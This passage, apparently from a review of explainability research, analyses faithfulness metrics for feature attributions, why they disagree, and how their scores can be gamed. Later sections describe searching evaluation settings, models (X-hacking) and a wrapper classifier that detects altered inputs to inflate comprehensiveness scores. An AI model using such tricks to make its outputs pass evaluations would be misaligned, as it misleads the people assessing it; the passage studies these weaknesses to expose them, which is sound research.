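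The same sparsity can also be too strict for one graph and loose for another. Suppose a molecule's class depends on a group of three bonds. At 90% sparsity, an explanation can include only 2 bonds of a 20-bond molecule, which is too few, but 10 bonds of a 100-bond molecule, which is more than enough. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that it is unfair to compare fidelity across different graphs at the same sparsity. Comparing methods on the same graphs avoids this problem, but the average can still favour methods that do well on graphs where the chosen level suits the model.

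*GStarX* (2022) adjusts fidelity for size by multiplying it by the share of the graph left out:

$$\text{Normalised fidelity}=\text{Fidelity}\times\Big(1-\frac{|R|}{n}\Big)$$

This corrects the order in the four-edge example, where the most important edge now scores 0.30 and the other three score 0.15. But it also implies an ideal size that depends on the multiplier, and nothing in the model determines which multiplier is right. With this multiplier, the best explanations with one, two and three edges score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.23, so two edges are best. If the multiplier were squared, one edge would be best, with 0.23 against 0.18 for two.

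The paper combines this score with a similar one for sufficiency and reports each method's best result among eight levels of sparsity. Every method gets the same number of attempts, but reporting the best of eight favors methods whose scores vary more. The best result also doesn't show which method is best at the level of sparsity a reader needs, although the paper does plot the full curves.

### Penalising large masks

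Insertion and deletion can give almost the same score to image heatmaps that highlight very different amounts of the picture. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) shows two heatmaps for one image of a handwritten digit on a noisy background. With a cut-off of 0.5, one highlights 25% of the image and the other 89%.

| Score | Focused | Oversized |
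|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Base score (higher is better) | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| Share of image highlighted | 0.247 | 0.887 |
| MSI (higher is better) | 0.617 | −0.019 |

Singh and colleagues see the similar insertion and deletion scores as a failure of those metrics. The scores are probably similar because the heatmaps rank the pixels in almost the same order. The two heatmaps had identical scores when the researchers changed a fixed percentage of pixels at a time, a procedure that uses only the order. If so, the similar insertion and deletion scores are correct, as they are for attributions A and B. The heatmaps differ in how many pixels they mark as important, which those metrics were not designed to measure.

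Their remedy is Minimality-Sufficiency Integration, or MSI. The base score compares the model's accuracy when it sees the highlighted pixels with its accuracy when it doesn't, and MSI then subtracts the share of the image highlighted. With an explicit weight $\lambda$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{MSI}_\lambda=\text{base score}-\lambda\times\text{share highlighted}$$

Singh and colleagues use $\lambda=1$, so highlighting another 10% of the image lowers the final score as much as a 0.1 drop in the base score. Of the two heatmaps above, the focused one scores higher for any $\lambda$ above 0.006, so the exact value hardly matters for this comparison.

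The weight matters much more when comparing methods. Singh and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, four related methods and their own method, LAX, which trains a small network to draw heatmaps. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a cut-off of 0.4 and the rankings that different weights would give.

| Method | Base score | Share highlighted | Rank, no penalty | Rank, weight 1 | Rank, weight 2 |
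|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.374 | 0.599 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.364 | 0.596 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.353 | 0.576 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Finer-CAM | 0.347 | 0.553 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| LAX | 0.345 | 0.337 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| KPCA-CAM | −0.094 | 0.272 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Without the penalty, Grad-CAM ranks first and LAX fifth. LAX leads when the penalty weight is between about 0.11 and 6.8, so its win requires a penalty but not a weight of exactly 1. The order of the other methods is less stable. KPCA-CAM moves from last to second when the weight doubles, despite its negative base score. Some of these swaps could be noise, because several of the gaps between the other methods are about 0.01 and have no error bars.

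On the other two datasets tested with the same type of network, LAX had the highest base score, so it would have won without a penalty. The weight still affected second place on the handwritten digits, which went to Grad-CAM for weights below 0.84 and to KPCA-CAM for weights above that.

LAX also has a built-in advantage on this metric because Singh and colleagues trained it to preserve the model's predictions while keeping its heatmaps concentrated, which is very close to what MSI rewards. On the standard metrics for CIFAR-10, LAX beat Grad-CAM on insertion (0.739 to 0.637) but did worse on deletion, where lower is better (0.581 to 0.384).

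A size penalty also lowers the score of a correct explanation when the model uses most of the image. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and advise checking the heatmap when MSI is near zero to see whether the task requires a large mask.

MSI also depends on the cut-off for highlighted pixels. Singh and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off that gives the highest MSI for each model and dataset. The best cut-off for one attribution method may not be best for another, so this choice can also affect the ranking of methods. The scale of the heatmap can affect it too. If the values run from 0 to 1, squaring them keeps the pixels in the same order but moves every value between 0.5 and 0.7 below a cut-off of 0.5, which shrinks the mask and lowers the penalty.

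## How far the metrics agree, and what disagreement means

Two faithfulness metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders even when neither contains an error. Suppose a model with three features gives these scores:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 only | 0.5 |
| 1 only | 0.2 |

One rationale names only feature 1, and another names only feature 2. As before, comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the named feature, and sufficiency is the drop from keeping only that feature.

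| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Feature 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

An explanation that names feature 1 scores better on comprehensiveness, while one that names feature 2 scores better on sufficiency. The scores contain no noise, and both metrics use the same model, input and removal method.

The reversal comes from feature 3, which raises the score by 0.6 when it joins feature 1 and by nothing when it joins feature 2. Feature 1 is therefore important to the full prediction but does little alone. With three features, this reversal can happen only if

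$$s(\{1,3\})-s(\{1\})\;>\;s(\{2,3\})-s(\{2\})$$

which requires the features to interact. Without interactions, the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of any rationale add up to the same total, the drop from the full input to an empty one. A rationale that scores better on one metric then always scores better on the other.

Neither more data nor combining the metrics would settle which rationale is better. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is −0.3 for both, so giving either metric slightly more weight determines which rationale scores higher. Removing feature 1 hurts the prediction more than removing feature 2 does, but feature 2 supports the prediction better on its own.

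Low agreement between metrics therefore does not prove that any of them is faulty. Experiments can still show how much metrics disagree on trained models, and some experiments give clues to the cause.

### Reliability tests from psychology

Psychologists check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results before they interpret its scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Richard Tomsett and colleagues applied this kind of reliability test to metrics for image explanations. According to Gevaert and colleagues, Tomsett's team found that the scores depended heavily on details such as the order in which pixels were removed and whether zeros or noise replaced them. The team concluded that metrics meant to measure the accuracy of explanations appear to measure different properties.

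Gevaert and colleagues extended this work to 13 metrics, 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets, with 256 images from each. One of their tests uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of how consistently several raters judge the same things. Each image takes the place of a rater, and the metric's ranking of the 14 methods on that image takes the place of the rater's judgments:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

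Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Alpha was fairly low for most metrics and highest on small greyscale images of digits and clothing. No metric was the most consistent on every dataset.

A low alpha is weaker evidence against a faithfulness metric than against a questionnaire. Human raters all judge the same thing, but each image is a different input, and the most faithful method may actually differ between images. A low alpha does show that an evaluator needs many images to get a stable average ranking.

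They also found low correlations between most pairs of metrics, but higher ones, from 0.54 to 0.92 on ImageNet, between versions of one metric with different replacement values. Like their comparison of removal orders, these correlations measure agreement about which images have good explanations, not about which methods are best. Some of the agreement between versions of a metric probably comes from the model, since an image with a high original score tends to keep a high score whatever the replacement.

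The disagreements also had a pattern that is hard to explain as random error. On the more complex datasets, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did better on some metrics, while DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and a variant of Integrated Gradients did better on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that coarse heatmaps suit some metrics and fine-grained ones suit others. But coarseness can't fully explain the pattern, because on ImageNet the fine-grained DeepSHAP beat Grad-CAM on a metric that removes whole segments of the image.

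### Tests with explanations of known quality

Another approach is to test each metric on pairs of explanations in which one is almost certainly better. As described earlier, Chan and colleagues counted how often each metric scored a real explanation above a random one. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best on average, but the results for individual datasets are less consistent. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the real explanation scored better. Importance correlation compares each token's attribution with the model's probability after only that token is removed.

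| Metric | BERT: film sentences | BERT: film reviews | BERT: news | Convolutional: film sentences | Convolutional: film reviews | Convolutional: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 75.4 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 71.4 | 73.5 | 81.7 |
| Sufficiency | 71.0 | 79.3 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 75.9 | 78.0 |
| Monotonicity | 75.9 | 75.8 | 68.3 | 72.4 | 77.1 | 75.1 |
| Importance correlation | 65.5 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

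Comprehensiveness has the highest figure in three columns and monotonicity in the other three. With 8,000 pairs per column, each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the two leads on film sentences could be due to chance, but the larger differences could not. On the convolutional network, monotonicity scores 3.6 points higher than comprehensiveness on film reviews but 6.6 points lower on news. The best metric on one dataset may therefore not be the best on another.

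The test assumes that real explanations are more faithful than random ones. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds for each pair of real and random explanations with a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the measured success rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate. They argue that $\varepsilon$ is small but don't measure it. Some of their real explanations use the length of the gradient, which discards its sign, so a word that counts against the prediction can rank first. On some texts, such an explanation could be less faithful than a random one.

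Two metrics can also pass this test and still disagree. On BERT, the average success rates of comprehensiveness and sufficiency are 76.7% and 73.6%, so, ignoring ties, the two metrics could disagree on anywhere from 3% to 50% of the pairs. Telling a real explanation from a random one is easier than ranking two real ones, which is what evaluators usually need a metric to do.

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, used a more gradual test on tabular data. They trained a logistic regression on artificial data and treated each feature's weight multiplied by its value as the correct attribution. They then shuffled the attributions among a growing share of the rows, which should steadily worsen the score from a valid metric.

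They tested three metrics:

- The area under an ablation curve measures how the model's performance changes as features are perturbed in order of importance. It was the only metric that got steadily worse.
- Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one method's explanations with the shapes of the others, without perturbing any inputs. It barely changed until half the rows had the wrong explanation.
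- The prediction gap on important features, or PGI, perturbs the top features by adding noise. It did not change steadily.

The PGI result may arise because PGI measures a different quantity from the attributions that Barr and colleagues treat as correct. Suppose two features have weights of 4 and 1 and values of 0.5 and 3. Their contributions, weight times value, are 2 and 3, so the correct attribution ranks the second feature first. But the same amount of noise moves the log-odds four times as far when added to the first feature, because the effect depends only on the weight. For continuous features like these, PGI gives its best score to a ranking by the size of the weights, so it can fail the test even if it measures the effect of noise accurately.

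Barr and colleagues score each method by its average bottleneck distance to all the others, which measures how typical its explanations are. They acknowledge that if most of the methods are poor, the best-scoring one will probably be poor too. The metric's disagreement with the other two metrics is therefore weak evidence about faithfulness.

The researchers also compared the metrics on four public datasets, using three attribution methods with four sets of reference values each, plus random explanations. The metrics showed little agreement on either logistic regressions or small neural networks, and this held for all three measures of rank correlation used.

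PGI's rankings also changed with the number of features it perturbed. On a dataset of spam emails, Integrated Gradients scored best with references from the opposite class when PGI perturbed up to 11 features, with a sample of the training data when it perturbed 12 to 41, and with feature medians when it perturbed more. PGI's correlation with any other metric would therefore depend on how many features the evaluator chose to perturb.

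### Agreement between rankings of methods

Many of Duan and colleagues' results bear on whether a ranking generalises, but only some concern disagreement between metrics. For example, layer-wise relevance propagation came last on one ImageNet network when the most important pixels were removed first, but did much better on two others. It may be less faithful to the first network, in which case the different rankings are correct.

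Comparing the two removal orders on the same network and images avoids this problem. In nine such comparisons, the rankings never correlated above 0.8. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of eight methods has a standard deviation of about 0.38, so moderate correlations can easily arise by chance.

Saifullah and colleagues found much more agreement in their tests on models that read documents. Five metrics correlated strongly with one another:

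- AOPC
- the area between the curves for the two removal orders
- sufficiency
- faithfulness correlation
- faithfulness estimation, which also compares attributions with changes in the score

Sensitivity-n, which compares the total attribution of a set of features with the effect of removing them, correlated moderately with these metrics (about 0.5 to 0.65). Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any other faithfulness metric.

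The shared settings probably explain some of the strong agreement. Nearly all the metrics used the same groups of features and the same replacement values, and Saifullah and colleagues had chosen the values that disturbed the models least. The five metrics also overlap, since AOPC and the area between the curves both use the curve for removing the most important features first. The study is good evidence that metrics can agree when an evaluator matches their settings, but it doesn't show how much they would agree under the settings used in separate papers.

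The two isolated metrics had a more basic problem. They barely distinguished between methods, so they couldn't agree with any other metric on how to rank them. Monotonicity was a pass-or-fail test that explanations usually failed, because one small dip in the curve was enough. Infidelity gave nearly the same score to almost every method. Saifullah and colleagues reasonably conclude that both metrics are unsuitable for this setting.

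That conclusion doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues' good results for monotonicity, because they measured it with a correlation instead of a pass-or-fail test. "Sensitivity-n" also has more than one meaning. Gevaert and colleagues compute it as a correlation, so higher is better, while Saifullah and colleagues treat lower values as better, presumably because they measure the size of the mismatch. Some apparent conflicts between studies may therefore come from comparing different formulas with the same name.

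Metrics also disagree when the explanations are written in ordinary sentences. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two metrics to score language models' explanations of their own answers. One averages three tests, and the other rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model then gives that answer. For about half the explanations, one metric gave the label "faithful" and the other gave "unfaithful".

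That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers labelled only the top quarter of scores on the first metric as faithful. If the second metric labels a share $q$ as faithful, two unrelated metrics would disagree on $0.25+0.5q$ of the explanations, which is half when $q$ is 0.5. If $q$ is 0.75, the metrics would disagree on half even if the second metric also labelled every explanation in the top quarter as faithful.

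The choice of metric still had practical effects. Dhaini and colleagues put the highest-scoring explanations into prompts for maths problems and compared the results with those from randomly selected explanations. The accuracy of one model, Mistral-7B, fell by 0.057 with the first metric and by 0.405 with the second.

### Three explanations for the disagreement

One explanation for the disagreement is that the metrics are all meant to measure the same quantity and some do it badly. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miquel Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), who concluded that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". On this view, researchers should find the most accurate metric and discard the rest. The pass-or-fail monotonicity test fits this explanation well, since it failed to separate methods that other metrics distinguished.

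Another interpretation of disagreement is that "faithfulness" names several quantities. In the three-feature example, comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction depends on a feature, and sufficiency measures how well the feature alone supports the prediction. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the two may be linked to necessity and sufficiency in the study of causation. If they are right, researchers have no reason to expect the two metrics to agree. Each quantity should have its own name, and a single ranking by "faithfulness" would be a mistake.

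Shanklin and colleagues defend a third view, that faithfulness is a single shared requirement but an incomplete one. It requires an explanation's claim about the model to be accurate, but attributions and rationales don't specify what that claim is. A rationale could mean that the prediction depends on the named features or that those features are enough to support it. An attribution could be a prediction of how much the score will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of a few important ones. An evaluator has to choose one of these interpretations before testing whether the claim is accurate.

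Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg had already called the requirement that explanations be faithful "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021). They proposed that an explanation should be faithful to the causal chain that people take it to describe. Shanklin and colleagues add a formal account of where existing metrics differ in how they complete this requirement.

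### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues write a faithfulness metric as

$$\mathrm{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e;x,s)=\underset{\omega\sim\nu}{\mathcal{A}}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big]$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $x$ is the input and $s$ is the model's score. The specification $\Sigma$ has three components:

- The comparisons, $\nu$, determine which altered inputs the evaluator compares with the original and how much weight each one gets.
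- The assessment, $\ell$, determines what counts as a good result for the explanation in each comparison.
- The aggregation, $\mathcal{A}$, combines the assessments into one number.

They rewrite eight metrics in this form, six of which appear below. They reverse the sign where necessary so that higher is always better.

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the rationale | Drop in the score | Mean |
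| AOPC | Inputs with the top features perturbed, for several numbers of features | Drop in the score | Mean |
| PGI | Inputs with the top features perturbed, for several numbers of features | Change in the score in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Input with only the rationale | Score on the altered input minus the original score | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs without random sets of features, all of one size | Drop in the score, paired with the total attribution of the set | Correlation |
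| Infidelity | Randomly perturbed inputs | Negative squared error of the predicted change | Mean |

The table helps show why two metrics disagree. Comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same assessment and aggregation, so they can disagree only because of their comparisons. If AOPC and PGI use the same perturbations, they differ only in whether a rise in the score counts in the explanation's favour. That difference decided which explanation did better in the earlier lending example.

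In the three-feature example, the rationale names feature 1. Comprehensiveness compares the full input with features 2 and 3, and its assessment is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Sufficiency compares the full input with feature 1 alone, and its assessment is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The two metrics differ in both the comparison and the assessment. Aggregation has no effect because each comparison gives only one number.

A rewritten metric also has to meet conditions that keep the comparisons, assessment and aggregation separate, so that an evaluator can't hide a choice about comparisons in the assessment. The evaluator can't use further model scores to choose the comparisons, and the assessment can use only the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. The aggregation can depend only on the assessments and their weights, and when each assessment is a single number, improving one can't lower the total. The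 explanation must affect either the comparisons or the assessment.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that this supports their explanation over the others. Each rewritten metric gives exactly the same ranking as the original, so the metrics differ because of their definitions, not because of how accurately researchers compute them. All the metrics also use the model's scores to evaluate an explanation. Shanklin and colleagues take this as evidence that the metrics share a standard of accuracy and differ only in the claims they test.

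The argument that poor measurement does not explain the disagreement holds for the formulas, but not for every experiment that uses them. A researcher can still estimate a formula with too few random samples or on altered inputs that the model handles strangely. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also accept that the choice of replacement value can be part of what an evaluator wants to measure in one setting and only a means of measuring it in another.

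The claim that the metrics share a standard is less secure, because the framework's conditions require them to share it. The framework would exclude a metric that judged an explanation by the model's internal computations, so the eight examples can't show that everyone who uses the word "faithfulness" means accuracy about outputs. It also excludes retraining tests such as ROAR, which change the model. The researchers acknowledge that an evaluator can sometimes split the same metric between assessment and aggregation in more than one way, so the table doesn't always identify a single source of disagreement.

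Their argument that an explanation must make a definite claim before anyone can test its accuracy does not depend on the framework. It also fits the three-feature example, where "feature 1" is the better answer if the claim is about which feature the prediction needs, and "feature 2" if the claim is about which feature can support it on its own.

### Doubts about the goal

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* (2025), by Steve Azzolin and colleagues, examines faithfulness in graph neural networks. Shanklin and colleagues report that the paper describes faithfulness metrics in terms of adjustable parameters and recommends choosing them to suit the task. They also cite its conclusion that faithfulness may not be "a sensible design goal", at least for these networks.

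Faithfulness could be a poor goal. For example, if every edge in a graph affects a prediction and an explanation has to include everything the network uses, only the whole graph is fully faithful. Giving the reader the whole graph is as unhelpful as giving them a rationale that names every feature.

This objection is strong against demanding perfect faithfulness but weaker against using faithfulness at all. An evaluator could allow a small change in the score, which might let an explanation with a few edges pass. The evaluator would then have to justify that tolerance based on what the reader needs. Shanklin and colleagues would treat the tolerance as another part of the requirement that the general definition leaves open.

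### Evidence that could separate the explanations

If poor measurement is the main cause, agreement should rise as evaluators reduce the errors. Noise lowers the correlation between two metrics even when they measure exactly the same thing. If the errors are independent, a standard formula from psychology gives

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two metrics, meaning the correlation between repeated measurements with each. Two metrics of the same quantity with reliabilities of 0.6 would have an observed correlation of only 0.6. An evaluator should therefore repeat each metric on the same explanations before interpreting a low correlation. If the corrected value is close to 1, noise is enough to explain the disagreement.

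Some metrics are noisy enough to noticeably weaken their correlations with other metrics. Gevaert and colleagues computed Sensitivity-n 100 times for each of 256 images, drawing new random sets of pixels each time. On large images, the results varied much more than those of a version that removes random segments instead of pixels. Noise can't account for every disagreement, however. It weakens a correlation but does not make it negative, so two metrics that reliably rank methods in opposite orders must differ in some other way.

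If the metrics measure distinct quantities, their disagreements should be predictable. Researchers could build models with increasingly strong interactions between features and check whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree more. The two should agree perfectly when the features don't interact. Metrics that test similar claims should also agree with each other more than with other metrics.

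The document study partly tests that last prediction. Shanklin and colleagues sort their eight metrics into three groups, according to whether they test predicted changes, the effect of disturbing important features, or how well the selected features preserve the score. Saifullah and colleagues found strong correlations among faithfulness correlation, AOPC and sufficiency, which come from different groups. This suggests that different definitions can often give similar rankings in practice. They found no correlation between infidelity and faithfulness correlation, which share a group, but this result is less informative because infidelity barely separated the methods.

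Metrics would disagree predictably if faithfulness were an incomplete requirement, but also if it were one name for several quantities, so correlations alone can't distinguish the two. A better test would fix the purpose of an explanation and ask people to choose a metric for it. If they settled on similar specifications for finding a bug, say, and agreed on different ones for deciding which inputs to collect, that would support the view that the purpose completes the requirement. The credit notices that Shanklin and colleagues examine partly support this view, since their purpose settles some of the choices but not others.

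If people still disagreed after accepting the same purpose, that would suggest they had different ideas of faithfulness. Comparing two models that produce identical outputs on every possible input but compute them differently would make the dispute clearer. Every metric in the table would give an explanation the same score for both models. If people judged the explanation faithful to one model but not the other, they would be using an idea of faithfulness that none of these metrics can measure.

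## What happens when the choices are searched or varied together

An evaluator who can vary the replacement value, batch size and normalisation together has far more possible tests than one who can vary only one of them. The evaluator can try all the combinations and report only the one that most favours a particular method. Reporting the results for every combination can instead help show whether a ranking is reliable.

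### Searching for favourable settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues showed how the first kind of search works. They combined three batch sizes, three replacements (normal noise, uniform noise and blur) and normalisation on or off into 18 settings, all based on common practice. They scored LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP by the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. The test images were 1,000 each from MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), 500 chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST and 100 ImageNet photographs.

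For each method and dataset, they searched for the setting that most improved the method's score relative to the other two methods. They started from a typical setting with the middle batch size, uniform noise and no normalisation, which ranked LRP first on PneumoniaMNIST and Saliency first on the other three datasets. In the eight cases where a method did not already rank first, the search moved it into first place three times.

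| Dataset | Favoured method | Score before | Best rival before | Score after | Best rival after | First after search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LRP | 25.19 | 20.23 | 37.79 | 46.23 | Yes |
| MNIST | KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 20.23 | 11.53 | 9.72 | No |
| FashionMNIST | LRP | 21.46 | 15.65 | 35.42 | 34.75 | No |
| FashionMNIST | KernelSHAP | 18.28 | 15.65 | 37.36 | 31.83 | No |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Saliency | 23.28 | 21.31 | 19.61 | 19.99 | Yes |
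| PneumoniaMNIST | KernelSHAP | 22.06 | 21.31 | 19.55 | 19.95 | Yes |
| ImageNet | LRP | 129.61 | 124.93 | 128.02 | 123.93 | No |
| ImageNet | KernelSHAP | 128.72 | 124.93 | 74.66 | 74.21 | No |

Only LRP's win on MNIST is clear. It comes from the same swap of uniform noise for blur that changed the winner in the earlier MNIST comparison, or a very similar one, since the scores are about double the blur scores reported there. On PneumoniaMNIST, Saliency and KernelSHAP each beat the other by only 0.4 points. Wickstrøm and colleagues give no error bars and report results on the same images they used for the search, so chance could explain both leads. LRP changes more on that dataset: it falls from first place to last, about 6 points behind the other two.

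On ImageNet, Saliency stayed first throughout, but the search shrank its lead over KernelSHAP from 3% to 0.6%. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that a smaller gap makes the findings less conclusive.

A search for the largest margin can miss a setting that gives a narrow win. The paper's printed formula subtracts the sum of the two rivals' scores from the favoured method's score, but the results fit only a search that compares the favoured method's score with the rivals' average. For KernelSHAP on MNIST, for example, the starting setting scores −21.5 on the printed formula and the reported setting scores −10.3, where lower is better.

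If they did use the average, three of the five failures are certain. A method in first place must score below the average of its rivals. The best settings found for KernelSHAP on MNIST and for both methods on ImageNet still left the favoured method slightly above that average. The two failures on FashionMNIST are uncertain, so the true number of failures is between three and five out of eight. The averaged ranking that Wickstrøm and colleagues propose as a safeguard can't settle the number, because it conflicts with these scores.

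### How much of the gain is a change of units

Wickstrøm and colleagues do not divide the area under the curve by the number of steps, so the batch size changes the scale of their scores. On MNIST, batches of 56, 28 and 14 pixels give curves with 14, 28 and 56 points. If each gap between points has a width of 1, these curves are 13, 27 and 55 wide. Halving the batch size from 28 should then multiply every score by about 2.04, and doubling it by about 0.48.

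Two of the supposedly manipulated MNIST results match these factors almost exactly:

| Method | Starting setting | Search favouring Saliency | Search favouring KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 51.41 (× 2.04) | 12.07 (× 0.48) |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 41.57 (× 2.05) | 9.72 (× 0.48) |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 49.25 (× 2.06) | 11.53 (× 0.48) |

Saliency was already ahead, so the search favouring it selected the larger scale, which doubles the lead in points, while KernelSHAP was behind, so the search favouring it selected the smaller scale, which halves the deficit. Neither search changed how the methods compare. The same happened in the searches favouring Saliency and KernelSHAP on FashionMNIST and in the one favouring LRP on PneumoniaMNIST, so five of the twelve searches changed only the units.

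The FashionMNIST results list KernelSHAP's starting score as 18.28 in one table and 21.45 in three others. The 21.45 is probably a mistake, because multiplying 18.28 by 2.04 gives almost exactly the 37.36 found by the search.

Wickstrøm and colleagues also searched for the setting that gives one method its best score, regardless of how other methods scored. LRP's score on MNIST, where lower is better, fell from 25.20 to 7.86. The lowest scores almost certainly come from the largest batches, and the larger batch size alone would lower LRP's score to about 12.1. The average height of LRP's curve fell from 0.93 to 0.60, so the real improvement was 35%, not the apparent 69%.

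The 18 settings amount to fewer than 18 distinct tests. Standardising the attributions cannot change a deletion score, which leaves nine settings. If changing the batch size mostly rescales the scores, as it did on MNIST, the three replacements account for most of the real variation.

A less restricted search could have a larger effect. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that an evaluator can define the perturbation in PGI so that the metric reproduces SHAP or LIME exactly and gives that method a perfect score. This is the extreme case of matching reference and replacement values.

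The evaluator can also search over models, since many models can predict equally well while producing different explanations. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues adapted automated model-building software to search among such models for one with a desired explanation, such as a low importance for a particular feature. For features open to this manipulation, a search guided by earlier results was on average three times as fast as trying models at random. Datasets with redundant features were more vulnerable, since a model can use one such feature in place of another.

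### Raising scores by changing the model

The model's developer can also improve a faithfulness score without changing the metric's settings or the explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) did this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency by making the model behave differently on texts with words removed. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

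They trained a second classifier to recognise whether a text is complete, contains only the words selected by the explanation, or contains only the words left over. A wrapper around the original model then acts on the answer:

1. If the text is complete, the wrapper returns the original model's prediction.
2. If the text contains only the selected words, the wrapper gives the predicted class a probability of 1.
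3. If the text contains only the leftover words, the wrapper gives that class a probability of 0.

Suppose the original model gives the positive label a probability of 0.7 for a positive film review, and 0.4 after the selected words are removed. Comprehensiveness is then 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The wrapper leaves the first probability at 0.7 but changes the second to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7. It also returns a probability of 1 when given only the selected words, which lowers sufficiency to 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, the best possible value for this text.

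The table shows results on film reviews, where each explanation selected the top 10% of words. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so it is changed back here to make lower values better.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
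| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Random words with the wrapper beat every real method without it on both metrics. The figures for random words are identical on another dataset of yes-or-no questions, which may be a copying error. But on a reading-comprehension dataset, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random words from 0.10 to 0.75, again above the best unwrapped method, which scored 0.31.

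The model's accuracy score on complete texts stayed the same on three of the five datasets. It changed slightly on the other two, where the second classifier sometimes mistook a complete text for an altered one. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, for example, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 90.7 to as low as 89.2.

On the texts people use, the wrapped model gives the same predictions and explanations as the original, yet their comprehensiveness scores can differ by 0.6. One could argue that the metrics are working correctly, because the wrapped model does depend on the selected words when it receives partial texts, but nobody uses the model on such texts. The score difference is a stronger objection to comparing models than to comparing explanations of one fixed model, since the wrapper requires control over the model.

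Training on partial texts, as Hase and colleagues recommend, would make these inputs familiar to the model but would not stop a developer from adding a wrapper. Another approach is to score the selected words with an independent model trained on partial texts. Hsia and colleagues tested one such metric, EVAL-X, and found that it could be gamed too, by selecting words that were common in training examples of the predicted class and rare in the others. This method uses no information about how the model reached its prediction.

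With ten such words, EVAL-X's model recovered the correct label for 83.7% of film reviews, compared with 92.5% for the original model on complete reviews. Hsia and colleagues count this as escaping detection because they allow a 10% drop. A 5% limit would have caught the ten-word version but not a 20-word version, which reached 89.4%.

### Training explanations on the metric

Researchers can also optimise for a metric openly. *Learn to Rank*, from April 2026, trains a network called AHA to produce heatmaps that score well on deletion and insertion. Training normally requires a score that changes smoothly with the heatmap, but sorting pixels makes the score jump whenever two pixels swap places. AHA's training therefore uses a soft version of sorting, in which a region can be partly included among the top *k*, to work out which small changes to the heatmap would improve its deletion and insertion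 scores.

The researchers trained on image regions because optimising individual pixels could produce heatmaps that exploit weaknesses in the classifier. They also varied the size and position of the regions. An optional refinement trains AHA for a few more steps on the image being explained, which improves the heatmap's score on the same metrics later used to evaluate it.

The table compares AHA with three other methods on a vision transformer. The last two columns come from a test that multiplies the image by the heatmap, so areas with low attributions fade to black. They show the average percentage drop in the model's confidence and how often the confidence rises.

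| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Drop in confidence (lower is better) | Confidence rises (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% | 42.3% |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% | 45.6% |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% | 13.3% |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 12.5% | 43.5% |

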